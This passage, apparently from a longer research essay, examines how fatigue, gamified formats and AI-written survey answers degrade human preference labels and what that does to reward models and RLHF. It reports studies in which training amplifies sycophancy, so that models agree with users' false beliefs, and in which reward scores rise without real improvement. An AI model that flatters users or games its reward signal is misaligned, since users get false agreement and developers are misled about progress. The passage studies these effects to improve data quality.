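Chatbot voting sites give visitors even more freedom. On Arena, people type their own prompts, so a visitor can ask for a riddle, a rude poem or advice about a dying parent. The votes reflect what visitors felt like testing. They can be a good source of preferences about those prompts even if the prompts don't represent the moral questions people ask a chatbot in private.

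The style of an answer can also attract votes. In 2024 the site's operators reported that length and formatting influenced votes, and they introduced rankings that adjust for both. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and ranked second. The version Meta had released to the public ranked far lower. This doesn't show that an entertaining style wins votes on moral questions, because the two versions may have differed in more than style and the ranking covered all kinds of prompts. But it gives developers who use public votes a reason to check whether the preferred answers are better or just more entertaining.

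A developer can keep the public audience but give visitors less choice over which cases they judge. The site could let visitors ask one question of their own, then show them a randomly chosen moral case. Visitors should be able to skip it, particularly if it is distressing, and the developer should record who skips what. If people skip dull cases as often as shocking ones, novelty-seeking is less of a concern. To check the effect of style, the developer can rewrite two answers to the same length and tone and see whether visitors still prefer the same one.

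### Testing a plain and a playful version

To find out whether entertainment itself changes moral judgments, researchers need to randomly assign people to a plain or a playful version of the same cases. Everyone should first accept the same neutral invitation and get the same pay, so the groups start out alike. The plain version would show a short text and answer buttons. The playful version would add cartoons, animations and the promise of a personality summary.

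Researchers should also randomly assign whether people have the option to treat both sides equally. With all four combinations, they could separate the effect of the format from the effect of forced choice, and see whether people are less likely to choose equal treatment when the question is presented as entertainment.

The main outcome should be the share of people who choose each answer on each case, because a playful format could shift verdicts without making anyone less consistent. Repeating a few cases a week later would show whether the format also makes people change their answers more often. Researchers should follow up with people who quit, since a boring form may lose those who would have answered carelessly.

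Different answers from the two versions wouldn't by themselves show which version is worse, because a dull form can also make people careless and pictures may help them understand a case. Researchers could invite a random sample from both groups to a calm interview, show them some of their cases again without their earlier answers, and ask for a verdict and reasons. The better version is the one whose answers more closely match these considered verdicts.

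A study needs about 1,560 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point shift on a single case where people are evenly split. If each person judges 13 cases and the format pushes all their answers in the same direction, for example toward sacrificing one person to save several, about 190 people per version may be enough. The estimate of 190 assumes that 5% of the variation in answers comes from differences between people, the value Andersson and colleagues used for nurses.

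Entertainment also attracts different people, an effect this experiment would leave out. Researchers can test that separately by randomly inviting people to either a fun quiz or a survey about moral decisions, then giving everyone who accepts the same plain form. If the answers differ, the quiz attracts people with different views or habits, and making the form more serious won't solve the problem.

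## How to check collected judgments for degradation

After collecting answers, a developer can look for signs that long sessions, repeated cases or points have made the answers worse. Every check misses some kinds of error, and most checks work only if the developer recorded the right details from the start.

### What to record with each answer

Suppose a labeler compares two answers about the colleague who steals food from the staff canteen. Besides the prompt and the choice, a useful record would show that this was the labeler's 41st judgment of the session, made 52 minutes after the start and nine minutes after a break. It would include how long the labeler took, which side each answer appeared on, and which related cases the labeler had already seen, such as this case once and eleven others about theft. The developer also needs the version of the instructions, the version of the form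 (with or without points), and a code that links each labeler's answers without revealing a name.

Position, time and exposure need separate entries because they help identify different causes. If verdicts change with the time since the last break, tiredness is a likely cause. If they change with the number of theft cases a person has seen, even across several days, desensitization is more plausible.

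| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts by position in the session | A shift toward one answer as the session goes on | An influence present from the first question |
| Flip rates early and late | Growing random error | Tired people who always give the same answer |
| Check items | People who don't read | Shortcuts on harder cases, and answers by AI |
| Response times | Answers too quick for reading | Slow but distracted answers |
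| Share of clicks on each side | A habit of clicking one side | A habit of picking the longer answer |
| Verdicts before and after a known change | Jumps caused by new instructions or staff | Slow drift |

Running many checks produces false alarms. If a developer applies six checks to each of forty labelers, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 12 of the 240 results will look suspicious by chance. A developer can limit this problem by choosing one main comparison before looking at the data and treating the other results as leads to investigate.

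### Plotting verdicts by position

When cases come in random order, every part of the session contains about the same mix of cases. The developer can therefore split the session into blocks and plot the share of "harmful" verdicts in each. If 200 people judge 30 cases each, each block of ten cases contains 2,000 answers, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 4.5 percentage points between the first block and the last.

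The plot should include only people who finished, so that dropout doesn't distort it. The line can be flat even when people's judgments change, because some may grow stricter while others grow milder. Plotting how much each person's answers changed from the first block to the last shows this, although ten answers per block give only a rough estimate.

If a points display makes people harsher from the first case, the line will also be flat. This effect shows up only in a comparison with people randomly assigned the form without points.

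### Comparing flip rates early and late

A comparison of flip rates is fair only if the time between the first and second judgment of a case is the same for both groups. One way to ensure this is to show people some cases at the start of one session and repeat them in a second session a week later, near the start for a random half of the people and near the end for the rest. If the late repeats have a higher flip rate, something about the late part of the session made answers less consistent.

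Suppose there are 2,000 repeated answers early and 2,000 late, with flip rates of 12% and 16%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{0.16-0.12}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.12\times0.88}{2000}+\dfrac{0.16\times0.84}{2000}}}\approx 3.65$$

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 3,800 tries. But the formula treats all 4,000 answers as independent, and they aren't, because some people change their answers more than others. Suppose that each person supplies ten repeated answers and that any two flips by one person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

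$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+9\times0.1=1.9$$

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.9, about 1.38, so $z$ falls to about 2.65. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 125 tries. This is still good evidence of a change, but much weaker than in the first calculation.

The factor of 1.9 applies because different people supply the early and late repeats. If the same 200 people supplied ten of each, a changeable person would raise both the early and late flip rates, and much of the difference between people would cancel out. If the correlation between a person's early and late flips were also 0.1, $z$ would be about 3.85. A better design therefore gives everyone some repeats early and some late.

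The rise from 12% to 16% also understates the damage, because only one of the two answers in each pair came late in a session. Under the coin-flip model, about 13% of early answers and 22% of late ones are coin flips.

Flip rates miss directional errors, but the direction of the changes can reveal them. If the 320 late changes in this example are random, about half should go from "harmful" to "harmless" and half the other way. A split of 190 to 130 would be hard to explain by chance. People tend to judge a repeated wrong more mildly, so the early changes may also lean toward "harmless", and only a stronger lean among the late changes suggests an effect of session length.

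Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's cases, with at least 20 other cases between a case and its repeat. In their example of a $5,000 project with 10,000 judgments, repeating 5% costs another $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, but this many gives only a rough estimate. Even if everyone would change their answer on 14% of repeats in the long run, about one person in twenty would change six or more of 20 answers.

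### Check items, speed and sides

Check items are better at catching people who pay no attention than people whose attention comes and goes. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) asked people to rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI assistant and hid three check items among the requests, such as an instruction to give a rating between 40 and 60. Someone who moved the slider at random would pass one such check about a fifth of the time and all three less than 1% of the time. Someone who read half of the items and answered the rest at random would pass all three about 22% of the time.

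Li and colleagues excluded eight of their 108 participants for failing at least one check. They also included six requests with obvious answers, three clearly harmful and three benign. The remaining participants rated the harmful ones 92 out of 100 on average and the benign ones 7. This shows that participants generally read the clear requests and understood the scale, but not that they thought hard about borderline ones. A developer who spreads check items randomly over the session can also compare early and late failure rates.

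Whether an answer was too quick depends on how much text the person had to read. Ten seconds is plenty for a table about two kidney patients but not for two long chatbot answers. Quick answers may simply reflect practice if they change on repeated questions no more often than the person's slower answers and are no more skewed in one direction. A slow answer isn't necessarily a careful one, since someone who took two minutes may have spent most of that time looking at a phone.

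Same-side clicking is easy to detect when each answer is randomly placed on the left or right. A careful labeler should pick the left answer about half the time, and only about one or two in a thousand careful labelers would pick the same side at least 24 times out of 30. A developer can also run this test on just the last third of a session, since some people don't start clicking the same side until they get bored.

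### Jumps on known dates

The fixed set of cases described earlier shows whether a change in the label rate comes from the cases or the people judging them. To test for a jump in the rate, the developer marks every change of instructions, staff or form on a timeline and compares the rates in the days just before and after each change.

Other things may change on the same day as the instructions, so a staggered start works better. A random half of the labelers gets the new instructions a week before the other half, and both halves judge the same cases during that week. Any difference between the halves beyond chance comes from the instructions. The developer has to rely on the fixed set to check for slow drift and for the effects of new staff, who can't be assigned at random.

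### Correcting for random error

When the checks show that answers have become noisier but not more lenient or strict, a developer can keep the data and correct the totals for coin-flip answers, as described earlier. To see how large the correction is in practice, Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political studies with 3,289 people and added a final question that showed the first choice again with the sides switched. People made the same choice between 73.0% and 80.7% of the time, averaging 77%.

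Under the coin-flip formula, 77% agreement means about 27% of answers are coin flips. Dividing by one minus that share is enough to correct a difference between two percentages, so an observed effect of 10 percentage points becomes $10/0.73\approx 13.7$ points.

The correction can change comparisons between groups more, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Suppose adding a safety warning to chatbot answers raises approval by 12 points among older labelers and 10 points among younger ones. If older labelers repeat 85% of their choices and younger ones 70%, the corrected effects are 14.3 and 15.8 points, so the warning has a larger effect on the younger group. In Clayton and colleagues' eight studies, the correction enlarged about 82% of the differences between groups, shrank about 12% and reversed about 5%.

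The same arithmetic helps separate random from directional error within a session. Suppose 70% of people favor A, and 13% of early answers and 22% of late ones are coin flips. About 67% of early answers and 66% of late ones will go to A, and correcting each figure for its share of coin flips gives 70% both times. But if only 60% of late answers go to A, the corrected figure is 63%, and coin flips don't explain the remaining seven-point gap.

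Clayton and colleagues also found a way to estimate consistency without asking anyone the same question twice. They compared pairs of choices that had some features in common, plotted how often a person's answers agreed against the number of features that differed, and extended the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the estimate was close to the consistency measured with a repeated question. This method could work for judgments about kidney patients described by a list of features, but not for judgments about chatbot answers, which have no such list.

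In Clayton and colleagues' surveys, consistency hardly depended on which options people compared. But in the kidney studies, people changed their answers far more often on hard cases, so a developer with moral data should estimate the rate of changed answers separately for easy and hard cases. The correction fixes only averages and can't identify which individual answers were wrong, which matters because a reward model learns from individual answers.

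### One greeting, three ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unreliable answers in two existing datasets of human feedback. The first was PRISM, in which 1,500 people talked to language models and rated their replies. The rating slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

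Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with ratings at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four types:

| Type of response | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 by one person | 25 |
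| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a story, rated 100 and 50 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood the task or didn't read the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

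The distinctions are useful because each case calls for a different remedy. If people have no view on a greeting, the developer should remove it from the dataset. If people waver between two reasonable standards, such as following instructions and being helpful, separate ratings for each standard will be more informative than a single overall rating.

The percentages are much less useful. Even if the 44 cases were a random sample of inconsistent ratings, the share of non-attitudes could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 71%. The search also left out everyone who rated a reply consistently, so these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. A wider search for similar prompts rated by the same person doesn't settle this either, because its results differ within the paper. Gaps of at least 15 points appear in 19.9% of the 683 pairs in the main results, but in 54.9% of the 43,933 pairs in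 an appendix.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that their types capture real distinctions. But they classified the cases using their own judgment that generic content gives people no plausible basis for a preference. They acknowledge that the coding involved interpretation and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

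Even the greeting's ratings have other possible explanations. PRISM participants rated up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation and two at a time later on. A plain "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may deserve a high rating beside a broken reply and a lower one beside a warmer reply. The coding didn't account for the neighboring replies. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a slider adds noise to a person's ratings because it is more demanding than picking the better reply.

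### Do inconsistent people judge more mildly?

The second dataset was PluriHarms, which contains ratings from the 100 participants who remained in Li and colleagues' study. They all rated the same 150 requests on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues first compared ratings of requests with similar wording.

For three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. These two requests may not be equivalent, since their average ratings were 80 and 65, and "maximize power" could sound like an engineering goal. In four other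 pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, and 7.9% of comparisons clearly reversed that order.

Ghafouri and colleagues then scored every participant's inconsistency and found that the less consistent half gave ratings that were 13.19 points milder on average. If inconsistency comes from carelessness, these milder ratings would be errors that make AI systems too permissive. They also found that removing the less consistent people flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

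However, the score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, rather than whether the person changes their answers. It divides the variance of the person's ratings on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of ratings picked at random from all their ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across the whole set. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations can therefore look inconsistent.

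The score can also make mild judges look less consistent than strict ones. Suppose a strict judge and a mild judge each rate five requests about violence and five everyday requests that belong to no theme. The strict judge gives 100 to all the violent requests and 0 to the rest. The mild judge gives 100 to the two worst violent requests and 0 to everything else. Both would repeat their own ratings exactly a week later. Yet the strict judge's ratio for violence is 0, while the mild judge's is above 1.5. Part of the link between inconsistency and mildness may therefore come from the formula.

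Some independent evidence suggests real differences between people. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated and more liberal people tended to give lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but most of the variation came from differences between the requests, which left little for any personal trait to explain.

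Degradation is also possible. A person who got tired halfway through and gave low ratings from then on would have a mild average rating and a ratio near 1. All 100 participants had passed the attention checks, but three checks are too few to rule out fading attention.

The 18.6% figure also needs a correction. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five people per request and compared the majority verdicts of different groups. Using only the more consistent half of participants changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The published figure seems to combine the two, since they add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%. The paper gives no comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would also change some close verdicts. Close verdicts were common because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline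 requests.

Neither analysis tests fatigue or gamification. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare early ratings with late ones, and no group rated the requests in a game. PluriHarms would be well suited to testing fatigue, because each person saw the requests in a different random order and typically took 65 minutes. If ratings became milder toward the end, especially among the less consistent half, tiredness would be a good explanation. Asking the same people again would show whether those who gave milder ratings have stable views.

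### What deleting inconsistent people removes

Deleting people with high flip rates can change the size of the majority in a dataset, even if nobody was careless. Suppose that 60 of 100 people always choose A, and the other 40 lean toward B and choose it 70% of the time. B then gets 28% of the answers. If the developer asks everyone twice and deletes those who gave different answers, all 60 supporters of A stay, but only about 23 of the other 40 do. B's share of the answers falls to about 24%, although 40% of people lean toward B.

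Filtering out inconsistent participants removes those with honest doubts. If a minority view is less familiar or harder to defend, its supporters may doubt it more, and the filter will then make the majority look larger and more certain than it is. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, male and non-white participants, so a strict cutoff would also remove a larger share of these groups.

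It is safer to exclude people for reasons that don't depend on their verdicts, such as answering faster than anyone could read, always clicking the same side or repeatedly failing obvious check items. Ghafouri and colleagues mention giving less weight to inconsistent people as a gentler option, but this weakens the same views that exclusion removes. They leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a trained model. A developer who filters should at least report the verdicts with and without the filter, and look closely at any case where the majority verdict changes.

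### Answers written by AI

Bored or hurried participants can also let an AI model answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and estimated how many had used a language model for at least one written answer. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, even though participants on both sites had approval rates above 98%. Xu and Malkin couldn't know who had used AI, so they based their estimates on signs such as pasted text. The rates may be lower in tasks that require only clicks, because asking a chatbot saves less effort there.

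Attention checks offer little protection against AI agents answering in place of people, because a language model reads instructions more reliably than a bored person does. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026), AI agents passed the attention checks in every run of a test survey. Such agents also make the collected judgments look less degraded on other measures, because they don't get tired or skip text. A sudden fall in the flip rate can therefore be a sign that AI agents are answering.

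Xu and Malkin got better results by telling participants in advance that they would record keystrokes, copying and pasting. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. On Prolific, nobody appeared to use AI after being asked not to, but so few people used it without the request that the difference could be chance. When Xu and Malkin tested AI agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI or refused to take the survey, so it is worth asking participants directly whether they are AI.

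In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors of AI-written text recognized answers generated from the question alone fairly well, but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey. The researchers then looked for patterns across all of each respondent's answers. The agents tended to answer more of the optional questions than people did, and their answers were more uniform in length.

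Combining such clues raised the average detection score from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real people, the method detected 27.7% of the AI agents. If 200 of 1,000 participants were AI agents, it would detect about 55 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 real people. The method is therefore useful for deciding whom to examine more closely, but not for rejecting work automatically.

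The method needs several written answers per person, so it can't be used on clicks alone. Asking for a reason after a random tenth of judgments would provide ten short texts in a session of 100, though nobody has tested the method on moral reasons. For clicks, the developer has to rely on timing, which side labelers pick, and knowing who the labelers are.

AI-generated answers may replace individual views while leaving the overall results looking normal. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back to compare four models, and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, play the part of each person in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in much the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual choices far less well than people's own repeated choices did. They also resembled each other more than the real participants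 did, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. Newer models may imitate people better, which would make them harder to detect.

A developer can estimate how much the judgments have degraded by asking a random sample of labelers to judge some new cases during a video call. If their verdicts on the call vary more than their online verdicts on similar cases, some of the online answers may not be their own.

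## What degraded judgments do to the trained model

The effect on the trained model depends on the kind of error as well as the number of degraded judgments. Random errors mostly narrow the gap between the scores a reward model gives to better and worse answers. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer can change which answer scores higher, and further training can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a strong tendency in the trained model.

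### Coin flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose 80% of attentive people prefer answer A to answer B, but labelers answer 20% of questions by flipping a coin. A then gets $0.8\times0.8+0.1=0.74$, or 74% of the clicks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two answers' scores, or reward gap, is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx1.39,\qquad \ln\frac{0.74}{0.26}\approx1.05$$

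The gap shrinks by about a quarter, but A keeps the higher score.

Coin flips also shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. The gap for a 55% preference shrinks by a fifth (from 0.20 to 0.16), while the gap for a 99% preference shrinks by more than half (from 4.6 to 2.1). Even an answer that every attentive person would choose gets only 90% of the clicks, so the gap can't exceed about 2.2. The reward model will still score a cruel answer below a clumsy one, but by too little.

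### When errors gather on hard cases

Random errors do more harm if tired labelers guess more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose labelers care equally about a polite tone, which they can see at a glance, and the safety of a third person, which takes careful reading to assess. When two answers differ in only one of these respects, 80% of rested labelers pick the better answer. Tired labelers guess at random on 10% of the comparisons about tone and 50% of those about safety.

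The better answer now gets 77% of the clicks when the difference is tone and 65% when it is safety. The reward gaps are 1.21 and 0.62, so the reward model gives tone about twice as much weight as safety. Rested labelers would split evenly between a polite but dangerous answer and a curt but safe one if the two considerations simply add up, but the reward model predicts that 64% will prefer the polite, dangerous one. Although the careless clicks were random, they bias the model toward tone over safety, and more labels from equally tired people won't remove that bias.

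The numbers are invented. In the kidney studies, people were far less consistent on hard pairs than on easy ones, but the researchers didn't test whether tiredness widens that difference.

### How training enlarges a small shift

Carelessness can also bias ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, less consistent participants gave milder harm ratings, though this link may partly come from how the researchers scored inconsistency.

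Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens to a model when some labels lean one way. They are concerned with distressed labelers, but the arithmetic is the same for a lean caused by repetition or points. Suppose people would normally choose A with probability $p_0$, and a share $f$ of the labels come from people who choose it with probability $p_0+\delta$. The recorded share is

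$$(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta$$

If the shift raises A's share by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels, A gains three points overall, however many labels the developer collects. This holds even if each labeler's state is independent of everyone else's. If labelers share a vendor and a schedule, their states may vary together, which makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its expected size.

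Without the shift, let people be evenly split. The share choosing A then rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward gap rises from zero to

$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx0.12$$

The next step is reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. An extra reward gap of $\Delta r$ therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$:

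| Penalty $\lambda$ | Factor by which the odds of A grow | A's share of the two, if they were equally likely before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

A penalty of 0.1 is realistic. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) used that value in *Two Minds Better Than One* for Direct Preference Optimization, to which the same formula applies. A penalty of this size amounts to raising the odds in the labels to the tenth power.

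Training amplifies real preferences in the same way. If 80% of people prefer A, training turns odds of four to one into about a million to one, and a three-point shift in the labels makes no practical difference. The shift matters when people are nearly evenly split, as they are on many contested moral questions.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits this pair of answers exactly and that training reaches its ideal end point. A real reward model fits many pairs at once, so similar pairs may reinforce the shift and others may dilute it. Developers also usually stop training before that point. The factor of 3.3 compares only two answers, so it doesn't mean that a behavior becomes 3.3 times as common across everything the model writes.

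### A hypothesis without data from labelers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. They measured no real labelers, and their values for $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrations. They suspect that people under lasting strain come to prefer answers that affirm a user's feelings at once and without reservation, and that models trained on their labels write such answers. Five predictions follow, each of which could also come true for another reason:

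| Prediction | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Labelers prefer affirming answers more, the longer they have worked with distressing content | The mix of tasks changed, or different people stayed in the job |
| Trained models are especially affirming when users write about trauma or loneliness, and not on factual questions | The developer wanted a warm tone for distressed users |
| Models whose labelers worked under different conditions differ most on such emotional prompts | The models also differ in data and training goals |
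| Affected models spend more sentences affirming feelings and fewer suggesting help | The instructions discouraged unasked advice |
| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support where others give a standard refusal | The developer changed its safety policy |

Only the first prediction concerns labelers directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The proposed pilot would test the measurements on three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, using 200 prompts and five answers to each. The pilot couldn't attribute a result to tired or distressed people, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model.

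### Sycophancy shows the later steps at work

There is better evidence about the effects of a biased reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the conditions under which training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under the ideal formula above, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. The exponential gives the top scores so much weight that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common, even if correcting answers score higher on average. The change is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

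To test this, the researchers added a user's mistaken guess to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

They then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the scores favored agreement and decreased where they favored correction. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

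These results show that a bias in the reward model predicts a bias in behavior. The researchers didn't examine the labelers behind those reward models, so the source of the bias is unclear. However, they cite an earlier analysis of preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after adjustment for truthfulness.

### Experiments with deliberately damaged labels

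Other researchers damaged preference labels on purpose and measured the result. Most reversed a share of the labels. Reversing 10% of labels is comparable to replacing 20% with coin flips, because about half of the coin flips will be right by chance.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced some of the real grades in graded comparisons with random ones, as might happen when labelers are tired. The experiment tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues reversed labels in several datasets and averaged the results of five tests.

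| Data and test | Damage | Comparable share of coin flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, smaller model | 10% reversed | 20% | −0.9 points |
| HH-RLHF, smaller model | 30% reversed | 60% | −4.5 points |
| Graded comparisons, RewardBench | 25% replaced | about 25% | −3.9 points |
| Graded comparisons, RewardBench | 50% replaced | about 50% | −8.6 points |
| Average of five tests | 20% reversed | 40% | −4.7 points |
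| Average of five tests | 40% reversed | 80% | −9.7 points |

When people judged the same six dilemmas a week apart, their verdicts were about as inconsistent as if 15% had been coin flips. This is less random error than the mildest damage in the table, so reward models seem to tolerate ordinary amounts of it fairly well.

Accuracy doesn't reflect all of the damage, however. With 10% of labels reversed, Wu's smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, though some of this may be normal variation between training runs. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for a larger one. Random errors also pushed the model toward a crude rule of scoring longer answers higher. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30%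 reversed.

Errors on hard pairs did much more harm than errors on easy ones. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the easiest pairs, where the reward gap was largest, or the hardest, where it was smallest. The smaller model changed its ranking on 23% of test pairs when the easy labels were reversed and on 40% when the hard ones were. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information, changed 44%. Tired people would guess on hard pairs rather than get them all wrong, so this experiment exaggerates the damage, but it supports the concern about hard cases.

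The effect on the final model can be larger than the loss of accuracy suggests. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained with a clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for a model whose reward model was trained with 30% of its labels reversed. In Wu's best-of-64 test, choosing answers with a reward model trained with half its labels reversed worked no better than choosing at random. That reward model's scores kept rising anyway, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

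Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the errors depend on features such as answer length. On one dataset, reversing 10% of labels this way lowered a small model's accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate fell from 87% to 34%. On another, the win rate fell only from 67% to 64% with 40% of labels reversed. The damage evidently depends a lot on the data, so a developer can't infer it from the error rate.

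None of these experiments added a consistent moral bias, such as a tendency to call borderline answers harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes an error called "systematic shift", but it moves each grade up or down with equal probability. The shifts largely cancel out, and accuracy hardly changed.

It is also unclear how many errors real datasets contain before anyone adds more. For HH-RLHF alone, Wu suggests 10 to 15%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) describes reversing the 25% of labels that a model disagreed with, after which training on the dataset gave better results. It attributes such errors to labelers' heavy workload, but the better results don't test that explanation.

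### Training methods that tolerate errors

Several training methods try to limit the damage, and each assumes a particular kind of error. The simplest assumes that every label has the same known probability $\epsilon$ of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, a version of Direct Preference Optimization that replaces the usual penalty with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}}-\epsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\epsilon}$$

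Here $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the ordinary penalty for the recorded label and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the penalty for the opposite label. In the example from the first section, the penalty was 0.31 for a click on A and 1.31 for a click on B. With $\epsilon=0.1$, these become 0.19 and 1.44. If the true choice is A and the label is wrong 10% of the time, the average penalty is $0.9\times0.19+0.1\times1.44\approx0.31$, the same as with a clean label.

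Correcting for random reversals makes a directional error worse. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, but a bias toward A raises its recorded share to 53%. A correction that assumes 10% of judgments are randomly reversed changes 53% to $(0.53-0.1)/0.8\approx53.8\%$, so the error grows from 3 percentage points to 3.8.

| Method | Assumption about the errors | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
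| Robust DPO | Every label is equally likely to be wrong, at a known rate | Errors gather on hard cases or lean one way |
| Estimating the error rate for each pair | Measurable features, such as length, predict the errors | The real cause is missing from the features |
| Filtering by a second reward model | Wrong labels are hard to fit | Everyone makes the same error, or a minority view is hard to fit |
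| Adding examples against a known bias | The developer knows which feature labelers overvalue | Nobody has noticed the bias |
| Subtracting points for a known fault | The developer can detect the fault reliably | The detector is wrong, or the model learns to evade it |

Xu and colleagues developed the second method. When they reversed 40% of the labels used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, standard DPO reached 65% accuracy, robust DPO 64% and their method 79%. But their method used answer length to predict which labels were wrong, and they had chosen which labels to reverse partly by length. With real labelers, the cause of the errors is unknown. A developer who has recorded each judgment's position in the session and the time since the last break could add these to the features the method uses to predict errors.

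Zhang and colleagues filter labels with two reward models, each discarding the pairs that the other fits worst. With 40% of labels reversed, average accuracy was 68%, compared with 63% for an ordinary reward model. In one of their examples of unreliable labels, a labeler preferred instructions for stealing a neighbor's jewelry to an evasive answer. Removing that pair seems sensible when training a harmless assistant, but the same filter could discard careful judgments that only a minority of labelers share.

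The last two methods can deal with directional errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' tendency to favor features such as jargon and vagueness to imbalances in the training labels, and reports that adding examples against these features reduced it. For sycophancy, though, the correction went too far, and the mismatch with human preferences grew slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest reward deduction for agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing such agreement. For both methods, the developer must first identify the direction of the errors, for instance by randomly assigning labelers to different session lengths.

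### The case that the damage is small

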